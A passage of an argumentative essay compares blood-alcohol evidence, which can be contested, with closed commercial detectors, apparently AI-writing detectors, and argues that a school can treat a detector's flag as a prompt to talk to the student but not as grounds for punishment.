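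But courts already accept evidence that no one can perceive unaided, such as the level of alcohol in a blood sample. The accused can contest it because chemists know how the test works, laboratories have measured its errors, and a second laboratory can analyse the same sample. These safeguards closely resemble the conditions above, so the objection applies only to evidence that no one can independently examine. It applies in full to a commercial detector whose maker will not disclose how it works or let outsiders test it. A school that uses such a detector can reasonably treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, but should not consider the score when deciding whether to punish them.
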